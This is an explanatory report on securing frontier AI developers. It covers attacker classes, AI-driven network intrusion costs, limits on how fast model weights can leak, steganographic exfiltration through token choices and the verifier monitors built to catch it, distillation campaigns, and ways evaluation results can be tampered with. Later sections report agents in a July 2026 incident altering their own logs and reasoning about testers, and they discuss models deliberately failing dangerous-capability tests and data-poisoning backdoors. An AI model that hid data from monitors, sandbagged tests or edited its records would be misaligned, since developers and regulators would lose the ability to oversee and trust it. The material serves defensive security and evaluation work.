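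Attackers have breached real companies through similarly mundane gaps. The break-in at LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update.

RAND accepts that an organisation may achieve a similar goal in a slightly different way, without implementing every control on its lists. It intends the lists to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. This is sensible for security teams but makes an auditor's job harder, because a missing control may be a gap in security or may have been reasonably replaced by another measure.

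### The draft standard for SL5

RAND's SL5 benchmark is a sketch, and some of the items it lists did not exist when RAND wrote it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, has begun to turn it into something a developer could build. The task force wants frontier developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Its first draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, concentrates on work that takes longer than six months, such as constructing buildings and getting chip makers to change their designs. The draft is written as additions to NIST's standard catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use. Its acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but this does not imply that they endorse it.

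The biggest change from RAND's sketch is the purpose of the protected model. RAND assumed that a frontier model would have to serve customers over the internet, and exempted production use from its requirement of complete isolation. Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose model may be worth more inside the company than as a product. Such a model can run on a network with no outside connection. Greenblatt's critic doubted that anyone could protect weights in use, and this setup partly answers that doubt because a model can be used without being on the internet.

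These protections severely restrict how people work. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in the enclaves that hold the most sensitive weights, and researchers may not write and run code there interactively. AI models run experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network. The draft requires the highest of five grades of staff vetting for anyone who enters the protected areas alone, but it also requires two authorised people to be present at all times, which rules out entering alone. Where encrypted links join two buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one is not enough to break the encryption.

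The draft also calls for chips that can block the host computer from accessing them, prove which software they are running, and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues find that current products don't meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host's processor for part of this protection, and makers of commercial chips generally don't promise that their products will withstand physical attacks.

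A customer-facing service needs a different design. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 facilities for running finished models, with one-way data links and formally verified rules for passing data between parts of the system. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and restrictions on changing their software, which would be hard for a company that releases new models every few months.

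Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance link can be safe from a leading state. Their draft requires developers to screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt or manipulate AI models, but they also say that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. A developer could therefore meet the requirement in full and still be vulnerable to these attacks.

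### Which official targets name an attacker

RAND observed in 2024 that developers' voluntary safety policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should be safe from, but had no concrete plans for security measures. Developers revise these policies often, so the dates matter. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale and recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. The standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 aimed to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most capable state programmes or sophisticated insiders. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for each developer to state which attackers its security should stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The code also lists security controls.

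OpenAI's recent language is vaguer about defence. In a statement on critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI describes in detail when a model counts as a Critical danger to others, for example if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. For its own protection, OpenAI says it has scaled up testing so that its safeguards and security controls are "appropriate" for such a model. That passage doesn't specify which attackers the controls should stop, so an outsider could not tell what would count as failure.

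Under an accord with the Trump administration, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, mentions no attacker class. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which treats only the model itself as a threat. A company could presumably meet that requirement without protecting its weights from spies.

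The deadlines are also awkwardly ordered, since a company may have to hire its auditor a month before it has a standard to audit against. A later RAND report on compliance in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care found that successful regimes depend on capable institutions, security requirements, verification and enforcement. An auditor provides part of the verification but needs requirements to check.

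A usable security target needs to name both the attacker the company aims to stop and the controls that serve as evidence of progress toward that goal. Naming only controls is more comfortable for a company, because it can always finish a list, while naming only an attacker leaves the auditor with little to inspect.

### When an attack costs $168

RAND's attacker classes specify a number of people and a budget, and AI models are changing what an attacker can do with both. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about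 $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network whose security design had passed a review and in which nobody had deliberately planted a way to break in. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with cyberattacks, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model more access at the start than the designers intended. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which puts its success rate above 78% with 95% confidence, by the same kind of calculation as for ten failed break-ins. This estimate applies only to this network under these conditions.

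At the median price, OC1's budget of $1,000 would pay for five such runs. RAND describes an OC1 operation as roughly comparable to, or less capable than, a single person of limited skill with a few days and $1,000. If the $1,000 defines the class, OC1 has become far more dangerous since 2024, and the SL1 controls no longer qualify as SL1. If the class means what such a person could do in 2024, the SL1 controls still match it, but many people with $1,000 now belong in a higher class. Either way, nobody can safely infer an attacker's ability from its budget.

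RAND expected some of its scores to become outdated quickly. It marked seven attacks whose nature could change very rapidly, including social engineering, password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI. Finding unknown software flaws was not among them, but AI models have improved at it quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test of this skill on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. RAND gave an amateur a score of 1 for this attack. If a rented model raised the amateur's chance of success above 20%, the score would become 2, and under RAND's rule the relevant controls would move from the SL2 list to the SL1 list.

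The upper classes have changed less. Neither model solved any of Irregular's "elite" challenges. Twelve of RAND's 38 attacks involve physical intrusion or human intelligence. A model can't physically break into a building, although it could probably help write a convincing approach to an employee. It also lacks an intelligence service's legal cover and decades of accumulated access. The AI Security Institute has pointed out that its simulated networks lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected company, and that the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A developer at SL4 should have those defenders and tools, and setting off alarms there should have consequences for the attacker. The result is strong evidence that the gap between the lower classes is narrowing for ordinary hacking, but only weak evidence about whether anyone could get close to stealing a frontier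 model's weights for $168.

The safeguards restrain people who use the public version of a model, but not a state with a comparable model of its own or a thief who has stolen the weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one with published weights, can also try to remove its restrictions. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability. The institute later found a narrower gap, but cautioned that this might not hold for the most recent jumps in ability. A developer planning a building for 2028 should probably assume that by then criminals will have something like today's best model without its restrictions.

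Cheap attacks also allow many attempts. OC2's budget of $10,000 would buy 59 runs at the median price. If a defended network stopped 95% of runs and the runs were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be about 95%. The runs wouldn't be fully independent, just as a red team's attempts aren't, and an alert security team would react well before the fifty-ninth run. Still, a defence that stops 95% of attempts gave more protection when each attempt took a skilled person several weeks. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

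RAND's scale remains usable if its users specify a date and an AI model when they describe an attacker. "Ten professionals with $1 million" was a reasonably complete description in 2024. In December 2026 it also needs to include which AI model they can run without restrictions, and how many copies. The defender should test its own network with the same model before an attacker uses it. The SL4 benchmark already includes automated attempts to steal the developer's own weights, and at a few hundred dollars a run, a developer could repeat them after every significant change to its network.

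## How much of the weights and datasets can get out, and how fast

An attacker who has broken into the servers that hold a model's weights still has to get the file out. Because the file is so large, a developer can estimate how long that would take:

time to steal = (file size after compression) ÷ (rate at which data can leave unnoticed)

If the weights fill one terabyte and an attacker can copy out 100 gigabytes a day without anyone noticing, the theft takes ten days. This time is a convenient measure of how difficult the theft is, because a developer can calculate it without knowing how the attacker got in.

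A compressed copy of the weights would still be useful to a thief. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size and usually makes the model only a little worse. Companies do this to run models more cheaply. The formula should therefore use the size of the smallest version a thief would still want.

The rate at which data can leave unnoticed is harder to establish. It is usually far below the network's capacity. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry a terabyte in about 13 minutes, but the jump in traffic would be obvious to anyone monitoring it. The rate also has to include every route out of the building. Suppose a developer has limited the possible leak through its model's answers to customers to 500 million bits a day, so that a terabyte would take 16,000 days. If it has overlooked a server that uploads a gigabyte of logs a day to an outside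 supplier, and a thief can fill those logs with weights, the time falls to about 940 days.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Limiting outbound traffic makes model weights take longer to steal. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had by May 2025 put "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its weights. The company described this measure as more experimental than the rest of its more than 100 new controls. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise thoroughly compromised its systems would find it very hard to remove the weights before being noticed. Setting the limits also required the company to learn what data was leaving and why, which helped it detect intrusions. Anthropic gave no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long stealing the weights would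 take.

For a terabyte of weights to take two years to steal, the developer would have to cap total outgoing traffic at about 16 kilobytes a second. A service that produces 10 billion tokens a day needs about 460 kilobytes a second just to answer its customers, which is 29 times the cap. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, and takes about four bytes to send.) If the developer raised the cap just enough to fit the answers, a thief who could replace all of them with weights would finish in 25 days.

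A cap is therefore a much better defence for machines that never serve customers, such as those that train models or store finished ones. (Anthropic describes its limits as a step towards networks with no outside connection, in case these become necessary.) For machines that serve customers, the developer also has to examine what they send.

### The game between attacker and warden

A thief who replaced answers with raw weights would produce pages of gibberish, which a simple filter would catch. A more careful thief would use steganography, hiding the data in the wording of ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit how much a thief could send like this. The method relies on the developer's ability to run its own model again and check whether the model would have given that answer.

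The paper defines the problem as a game. The attacker controls the server that runs the model and has an accomplice outside. The defender uses a program called the warden, which decides whether a response looks suspicious. A round goes as follows.

1. The attacker receives a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the weights, and a seed, the number from which the server generates its random choices.
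2. The attacker writes a response.
3. The warden examines the seed and the response, and either flags the response or lets it through.
4. If it lets the response through, the accomplice tries to reconstruct the string.

The attacker wins only if the accomplice recovers every bit. The warden's two performance measures are how often it flags an honest response and how much better than blind guessing an attacker can do against it.

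Rinberg and colleagues deliberately make the attacker strong. The attacker and accomplice can share a secret key of any length and know the model's probabilities for every token, and in one version of the game the accomplice also knows the seed. Assuming that the accomplice knows the probabilities is somewhat realistic, since an accomplice might already have stolen a smaller model or trained an imitation that behaves much like the original on certain prompts. Because the game uses a random string, which can't be compressed, a developer has to allow separately for the advantage an attacker would gain from compression.

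### Fixed seeds, and why honest runs still differ

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one at random, favoring tokens with higher scores. One common method, the Gumbel-Max trick, adds a random amount to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random amounts come from the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can generate the same amounts and work out which token the server should have picked.

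In the proposed scheme, the developer logs every prompt, response and seed. A separate verification server randomly samples the logs and recomputes the winning token at each position. Checking a response takes less computation than generating it, because the response already exists, so the model can process all the positions in one pass. For short texts, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this makes the hardware three to five times as productive.

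The warden can't simply flag every difference, because rounding sometimes keeps even honest tokens from matching. Computers round their results, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on details such as how many other requests the server is handling. Usually this doesn't matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can change which one the model outputs.

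Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times and merged the responses into a tree that branched wherever the texts diverged. About 95% of the points had a single continuation, about 5% had two, and 0.2% had more. When they ran a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on their own machines, 99.8% of the points had a single continuation. Much of the variation therefore comes from how a busy service runs a model rather than from the model.

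A warden that flagged every mismatch would constantly raise false alarms about honest servers, but one that ignored mismatches would let a thief put any token in those positions.

### From a score for each token to a limit in bits

The warden instead estimates how likely the token in the response was to have won with the recorded seed, allowing for small errors in the model's scores. Suppose the best total at some position is 7.31, another token has 7.30, and a third has 4.00. Rounding could easily explain why the response contains the token with 7.30, but not the one with 4.00. The warden accepts a token if its estimated probability is above a threshold, which the developer sets using honest traffic.

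In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the estimate wrongly gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the most suspicious score possible. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a check on how highly the model had ranked the token before the seed was applied. A token that fails the probability test counts as "suspicious" if it is among the model's top few choices, for example the top eight, and as "dangerous" if it is not.

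These rules limit how much a thief can send. If the warden accepts only one token at a position, the thief can send nothing there. If it accepts *k* tokens, the thief can send at most log₂ *k* bits, which is one bit for two tokens and three bits for eight. If 97 positions in a 100-token response allow one token, two positions allow two, and one position allows eight, the response can carry at most 2 + 3 = 5 bits, or 0.05 bits per token.

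If the average is *r* bits per token, at most 2^(*rℓ*) different responses of *ℓ* tokens can get past the warden. The attacker's chance of sending *n* bits then exceeds the chance of guessing them by at most (2^(*rℓ*) − 1)/2^*n*. This advantage is negligible until *rℓ* gets close to *n*, so sending the whole file takes about *n*/*r* tokens. The limit covers any method of hiding data in the choice of tokens, provided the attacker never wants to trigger a flag.

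Tighter limits are possible if the accomplice doesn't know the seed and the attacker has little time to search for convenient responses. With two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, the limit is only slightly above 0.02 bits per token. (For a stricter arrangement, which should do better still, the paper prints a formula that gives 0.86 bits with the same values. It presumably contains a mistake.)

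The value of *r* has to be measured, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Rinberg and colleagues measured it on ordinary conversations, but an attacker could look for prompts that produce many near-ties. The researchers say it is still an open question how much this would help the attacker. A developer that wants to rely on the limit should measure *r* on the worst prompts it can find.

### What the tests found

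Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and responses of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the scheme cut the information a thief could send to less than 0.5% of what they could send without it. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about a day.

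The example gives the traffic as "1000Gb" a day. "Gb" normally means gigabits, but at that rate a terabyte would take eight days to leave, so the example's arithmetic works only if "Gb" is read as gigabytes.

The false-alarm rate is also unclear, and this matters more. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower. The lower figure is probably the intended one, because the paper's graphs measure the rate in per cent. If a service sent 10 billion tokens a day and the warden checked them all, it would class 1 million honest tokens as dangerous every day at the lower rate, or 100 million at the higher one.

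The 200-fold slowdown is also presumably measured against a thief who can choose freely from the whole vocabulary, which carries about 16 bits per token but produces gibberish. A thief who has to write plausible text is already much slower. If plausible text could carry 1 bit per token, a limit of 0.08 bits (0.5% of 16) would slow the thief only about 12 times. A developer that already filters out gibberish therefore gains less from the scheme than the 200-fold figure suggests, although the limit itself is just as strong either way.

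### A worked example

A one-terabyte weight file holds 8 × 10¹² bits. If a service sends 10¹⁰ tokens a day and a thief can send 10 bits per token, the thief gets out 10¹¹ bits a day and finishes in 80 days. A limit of 0.05 bits per token, 0.5% of that rate, allows 5 × 10⁸ bits a day. The table also shows a copy of the file compressed to a quarter of its size, and a 30-kilobyte file such as a short description of a secret technique.

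| Bits per token | Whole file | Compressed file | 30-kilobyte secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 days | 20 days | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.05 | 16,000 days | 4,000 days | 41 seconds |

A defence that would make the weights take more than a decade to leak would delay the secret by less than a minute. No reasonable adjustment helps, because for the secret to take a year to leak, the developer would have to limit leakage to about 660 bits a day across the whole service.

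The time needed to steal the compressed file also depends on how busy the service is. At a trillion tokens a day, a hundred times as many as in the previous example, it would take 40 days even with the limit in place. As a company gains customers, the file can therefore be stolen faster unless the company also improves its checks.

However, the accomplice has to receive the answers. Someone whose accounts get only 1% of the traffic needs 100 times as long, which raises the 40 days back to 4,000. This is a good reason to limit how much each customer can request and to verify who the heavy users are. Rinberg and colleagues recommend both, along with a rule that no message may leave unless it answers a request.

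### Adding up weak evidence

A verifier that raises an alarm at the first mismatched token will often flag honest responses. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) looked for a better rule in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. (Warr works for Anthropic and is also an author of the earlier paper.) In their tests on four models, between 0.4% and 1.75% of honest tokens differed when the verifier ran the model again, and 41 to 87% of honest responses contained at least one difference.

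They first tried raising an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. This rule raised a false alarm in nearly every honest run of 250 responses, which is unsurprising because each run contained about 50,000 to 110,000 tokens. Even if only 0.01% of those were wrongly classed as dangerous, there would be roughly 5 to 11 per run. The rule also missed every attack by a simulated thief who did not know the seed, because that thief's tokens were all among the model's top choices and so were classed only as suspicious. Rinberg and colleagues had left each developer to decide how to combine the scores, so the result is evidence against this way of using their scheme, but not against the limit in bits.

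Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up evidence over many responses. They look for mismatches at positions where one token had a clear lead, because rounding is unlikely to cause a mismatch there. They use responses from a period when they trust the server to estimate an upper limit on how often an honest response contains such a mismatch. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after every response.

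For example, suppose at most 10% of honest responses contain a mismatch of this kind. The monitor could multiply the score by 5 after each response with a mismatch and by 5/9 after each response without one. For an honest server, the average factor is at most 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If a thief's activity raises the share of responses with a mismatch to 50%, the score typically passes 200 after about ten responses.

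The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 200, however long the monitor runs (Ville's inequality). Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for errors in the estimate of honest behaviour, so the chance of any false alarm over the life of the system is at most 1%. The guarantee no longer holds if the prompts, the model or the hardware change, and the developer then has to measure honest behaviour again.

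In tests, this monitor caught a thief who did not know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed can stay closer to honest behaviour. With Qwen3-32B, the monitor still caught such a thief in every run at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest runs vary more, it never caught one at 0.030 bits per token within 250 responses.

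The service in the worked example would send 250 responses in about a second, so a real monitor would have far more evidence. The extra evidence helps only if the thief causes more mismatches than the honest limit allows. A thief who stays below the limit can continue indefinitely, but at 0.03 bits per token and 10 billion tokens a day, stealing a terabyte would take about 27,000 days. The rate at which data can leak unnoticed depends on the model and the machines that run it, so a developer has to measure it again for each combination.

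### What the scheme has to trust

Rinberg and colleagues' scheme assumes that the attacker controls the server that runs the model but not the systems that check it. The verification server has to run the right code and must not become another way out for the weights. The logs have to be complete and match what was actually sent out. The attacker must not know which responses the developer will check or influence the seeds, because an attacker who can choose the seeds can send messages through that choice while every token still matches.

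These conditions are demanding, but the verification server is easier to protect than the machines it checks. It doesn't have to be fast or serve customers, and it needs to send out little more than its verdicts. It can also check a random sample of responses instead of all of them. If 1% of responses carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

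The scheme doesn't cover several ways of getting data out. A developer's employee with valid credentials can copy the weights to outside storage, and a burglar can carry off a disk. A thief on the server can also send data through the timing of the answers instead of their wording. The experiments didn't cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft the text. Some versions of it would let a thief send more data.

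Backups can greatly reduce how much data an attacker has to steal from the developer. An attacker who obtains an encrypted backup of the weights, perhaps from a company that stores it, needs only the key to read it. The weights have then left by a route that nobody was checking, and a typical key is only 32 bytes long, so the limit on answers sent to customers would not delay its theft by even a second. When a developer calculates how long it would take to steal the weights, it should count an encrypted copy as safe only if the key is at least as hard to steal as the weights.

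Hardware might make some of this less important. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important areas for AI security, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data even while a program is using it. If either technology worked as intended, an attacker who controlled the server's ordinary software could not read the weights, so they would have nothing to send.

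### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of model theft. A fast theft finishes before anyone can react. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives the security team a chance to stop it. A slow one takes so many months or years that the model may be worth little by the time the thief has all of it.

A thief who stays below the unnoticed rate has to finish copying the model while it is still worth stealing. If the developer expects its model to be worth stealing for two years and the smallest useful copy is 250 gigabytes, the unnoticed rate over all routes combined must be below about 340 megabytes a day to keep the thief from finishing in time. A developer could adopt this limit as a target and test it by having a red team try to move harmless data out at that rate.

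A thief who goes faster has to finish before the security team stops the theft. If copying the whole file would take 25 days at full speed and the team stops it after three, the thief gets 12% of the file. Part of a weight file is usually not enough to run the model, but the thief may come back for the rest. The developer should therefore add up the losses from all known incidents involving the same model.

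In the paper's example of a fast theft, 10,000 servers each send one ten-thousandth of the weights. If the weights total a terabyte, each server sends only 100 megabytes, which might not look unusual on any single machine. To stop this, the developer needs a limit on the total sent by all servers as well as on each server, and it has to apply automatically because there is no time for people to discuss a response.

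Thefts from ordinary companies show that this speed is realistic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used its Claude models to break into other firms. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider. At an enterprise software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. The intruders were looking for customer records, and none of these victims was protecting model weights. But if a developer's staff need a day to respond to an alarm, a theft at this speed could be over before they act.

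### Datasets

The time-to-steal formula is less useful for training data because it assumes that the thief needs the whole file. A thief who gets 1% of a dataset can train on that 1%, so the loss begins with the first useful record.

The number of bytes stolen is also a poor guide to their value. For example, a ten-terabyte dataset might contain 100 gigabytes of worked solutions that the developer paid experts to write, with the rest coming from public websites. A thief who copied five terabytes of the web pages would have half the dataset but almost nothing that a rival couldn't collect. Copying 50 gigabytes of the solutions would take only 0.5% of the data but half of what makes it valuable.

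A better measure is the share of the developer's unique data (data a rival could not get elsewhere) that the attacker could copy. The developer could count records or, better, weight them by what it would cost a rival to replace them. If the experts' solutions cost $20 million and an intruder could have read a quarter of them, the exposure is about $5 million. This figure is approximate because it treats every record as equally expensive, and because carefully chosen public data can also be worth more than the raw pages. But it draws attention to the small folders that matter most.

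The risk of theft also depends on how many copies exist. A model's weights have to be on the machines that run it, but training data tends to spread further, to the people who clean it, the teams that test on it and the suppliers who produced it. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is 18% with ten copies and 8% with four. Copies that share passwords or a storage company aren't independent, and a single break-in may expose them all.

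Suppliers are a particular problem because the developer doesn't control their networks. One intruder in Anthropic's report broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A company that prepares training data for several AI developers would be a similarly attractive target. A developer should know how much of its unique data the largest supplier holds and whether the supplier deletes its copy after delivery. It could also plant a few different invented records in each supplier's copy so that it can trace a leaked dataset to its source.

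Limits on outgoing traffic still help. Training data doesn't need to be on the servers that answer customers, so the developer can set a much lower cap on the machines that store it. At 10 gigabytes a day, the 100 gigabytes of solutions would take ten days to copy out. That might be long enough to catch the thief, who could by then have taken much of the value.

### Distillation

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without taking its weights, through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies do this legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a rival can do it by opening accounts and asking millions of questions.

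In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns against Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic identified MiniMax from request metadata and infrastructure indicators, and compared the timing with the company's public product plans. Anthropic is accusing its competitors, but it was in a good position to see the traffic.

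Such a campaign doesn't change anything in the time-to-steal formula. The answers are exactly what the model should have written, so replaying them would reveal no errors, and the volume is modest. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would produce 16 billion tokens, less than two days' output from the service in the worked example. A developer could truthfully report that its weights would take 16,000 days to steal while a rival was acquiring many of the model's abilities within weeks.

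Those answers would also be cheap, costing $160,000 at an assumed $10 per million tokens. The rival doesn't get the same model, since it still needs its own model to train, the computers to train it, and people who know how. The developer therefore loses less from distillation than from theft of the weights, but distillation is much easier to carry out.

Distillation needs a different measure, such as the number of answers a rival would need to reach a given level of ability. A developer could estimate this by distilling its own model. It would train a small model on 100,000 answers, then a million, then ten million, and see how quickly the small model improves on a fixed set of tests. Repeating the exercise with a defence in place would show whether the defence helps. According to Anthropic, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning as well as collect its answers, so it would also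 be useful to compare training with and without the reasoning.

The developer could then compare that number with how many answers a rival collects before anyone stops it. Limits on each account help only if the developer can tell when thousands of accounts belong to the same customer. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but 13 million exchanges had already taken place.

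Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted seven kinds of misuse since December 2025, including distillation. Only one of the misuse cases in the report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a distillation case.

Releasing a new model gives less protection against distillation than against slow theft of weights. Someone who has spent a year extracting an old model's weights may have to start again when a better one comes out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

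## What counts as tampering with a verification result, and how to measure it

To protect a test result, the developer has to protect the steps that lead from the model to the figure somebody reads before making a decision. Limits on outgoing data don't protect those steps.

### From the model to the report

Suppose a developer has promised to add stronger safeguards before it releases any model that solves at least 20% of a set of 400 hacking tasks. Its new model would solve 88 of them, or 22%, if the developer ran the test as agreed. Someone who wants to avoid the stronger safeguards would only have to turn nine successes into failures, which would lower the score to 79, and they could do this at any step in producing the result.

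| Link | A change that would bring the score below 20% |
|---|---|
| Model | Test an earlier, weaker version, or leave on safeguards that make the model refuse |
| Questions | Replace nine tasks the model can solve with nine it can't |
| Test environment | Cut the time allowed, or remove a tool |
| Grading | Edit the marking program so that it rejects some correct solutions |
| Stored record | Change nine entries from "solved" to "failed" |
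| Report | Write 18% instead of 22% |

A manager who compared the report with the stored records would catch only the false figure in the report. After any of the other changes, the report and the records agree, but both are wrong.

Changes to the test environment or the marking program are especially powerful because one edit can affect all 400 tasks. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), part of a research newsletter, describes how two OpenAI researchers changed two settings and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official setup had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and eventually its older actions too. OpenAI published the changes, so it deceived nobody, but an insider who secretly made the opposite changes to a test of dangerous abilities could cut the score by almost two-thirds without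 editing any answers.

A result can also apply to the wrong model even if no one cheats. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and confirmed the fix with its own tests. The institute could not properly test the final configuration, so its findings describe a different configuration from the one OpenAI released.

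A report can mislead even when every figure in it is true. Suppose a developer wants a score below 20%, and one run in six would fall below that by chance. If it ran the test five times and reported only the lowest score, it would have a 60% chance of getting the result it wanted. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They also warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its system, and recommend that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold.

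Whether reporting the lowest of five runs is tampering depends on what the parties agreed, so somebody has to write down the agreed check in advance, including the model version, tasks, settings, marking rules and number of runs. Without that record, nobody could say whether 13.3% or 38.3% was the true score.

### Misleading results that nobody tampered with

A test can be run and recorded honestly even if the model has been tampered with. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how attackers who poisoned a coding model's training data could make it write insecure code only when two cues appear together, such as code in an American style and the name of a particular company. Testers who never combined the two would see nothing wrong. Planting such a backdoor may take few malicious documents. The paper cites research in which 250 were enough for models with up to 13 billion weights.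 The test record would be accurate about every answer the model gave, so protecting the record better wouldn't help. The developer would need a better test or cleaner training data.

The timing matters if the attacker replaces the whole model. Banerjee warns that someone with access to the machines that serve customers could swap in weights they had trained themselves. Doing this just before the test is tampering, because the score no longer describes the model the developer meant to test. If the swap happens after the test, the score is still correct for the tested model, but customers are using a different one. Comparing the hashes of the tested and released files would expose the mismatch in both cases.

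Flawed tests are common enough that a strange score is poor evidence of tampering. ExploitGym, the hacking test at the centre of the July 2026 incident, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. If all 198 were impossible, a model that solved every other task would score 78%, and a policy that required stronger safeguards at 80% would never take effect.

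Leaked answers are a borderline case. Using a stolen answer key is tampering, but test questions can also get into a model's training data by accident, because somebody posted them on a website that the developer copied. It makes sense to count accidents separately, since stronger defences against attackers wouldn't prevent them.

The most troublesome problem closely related to tampering is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. A model might deliberately fail hacking tasks that it could solve. The log would then be complete, the marking correct and the report accurate, but the developer would still underestimate the model. A company could therefore score perfectly on every measure of tampering and still release a dangerous model. This is plausible because models do reason about how testers will judge them, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". The agents in the July incident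 spent days doing this.

A model tampers with a verification result if it changes the log of what it did, as some of the July agents did. A model that gives a wrong answer on purpose misleads its testers, but that isn't tampering.

### Who must be unable to cheat

Sometimes the developer is the victim of tampering. An outsider, an employee or an AI agent changes a result that the developer then relies on. Banerjee's example from another field is Stuxnet, a sabotage program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Because a developer in this position wants to know the truth, it can protect its results with its own staff, logs and cryptographic keys, as long as the attacker doesn't control them.

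Those measures protect very little when the developer itself is deceiving a regulator, an auditor or a treaty partner. A signature made with the developer's key proves that the developer approved the record, but the record may still be false. An outsider needs something the developer can't alter, such as the outsider's own copy of the record, questions the developer has never seen, or the ability to rerun the test.

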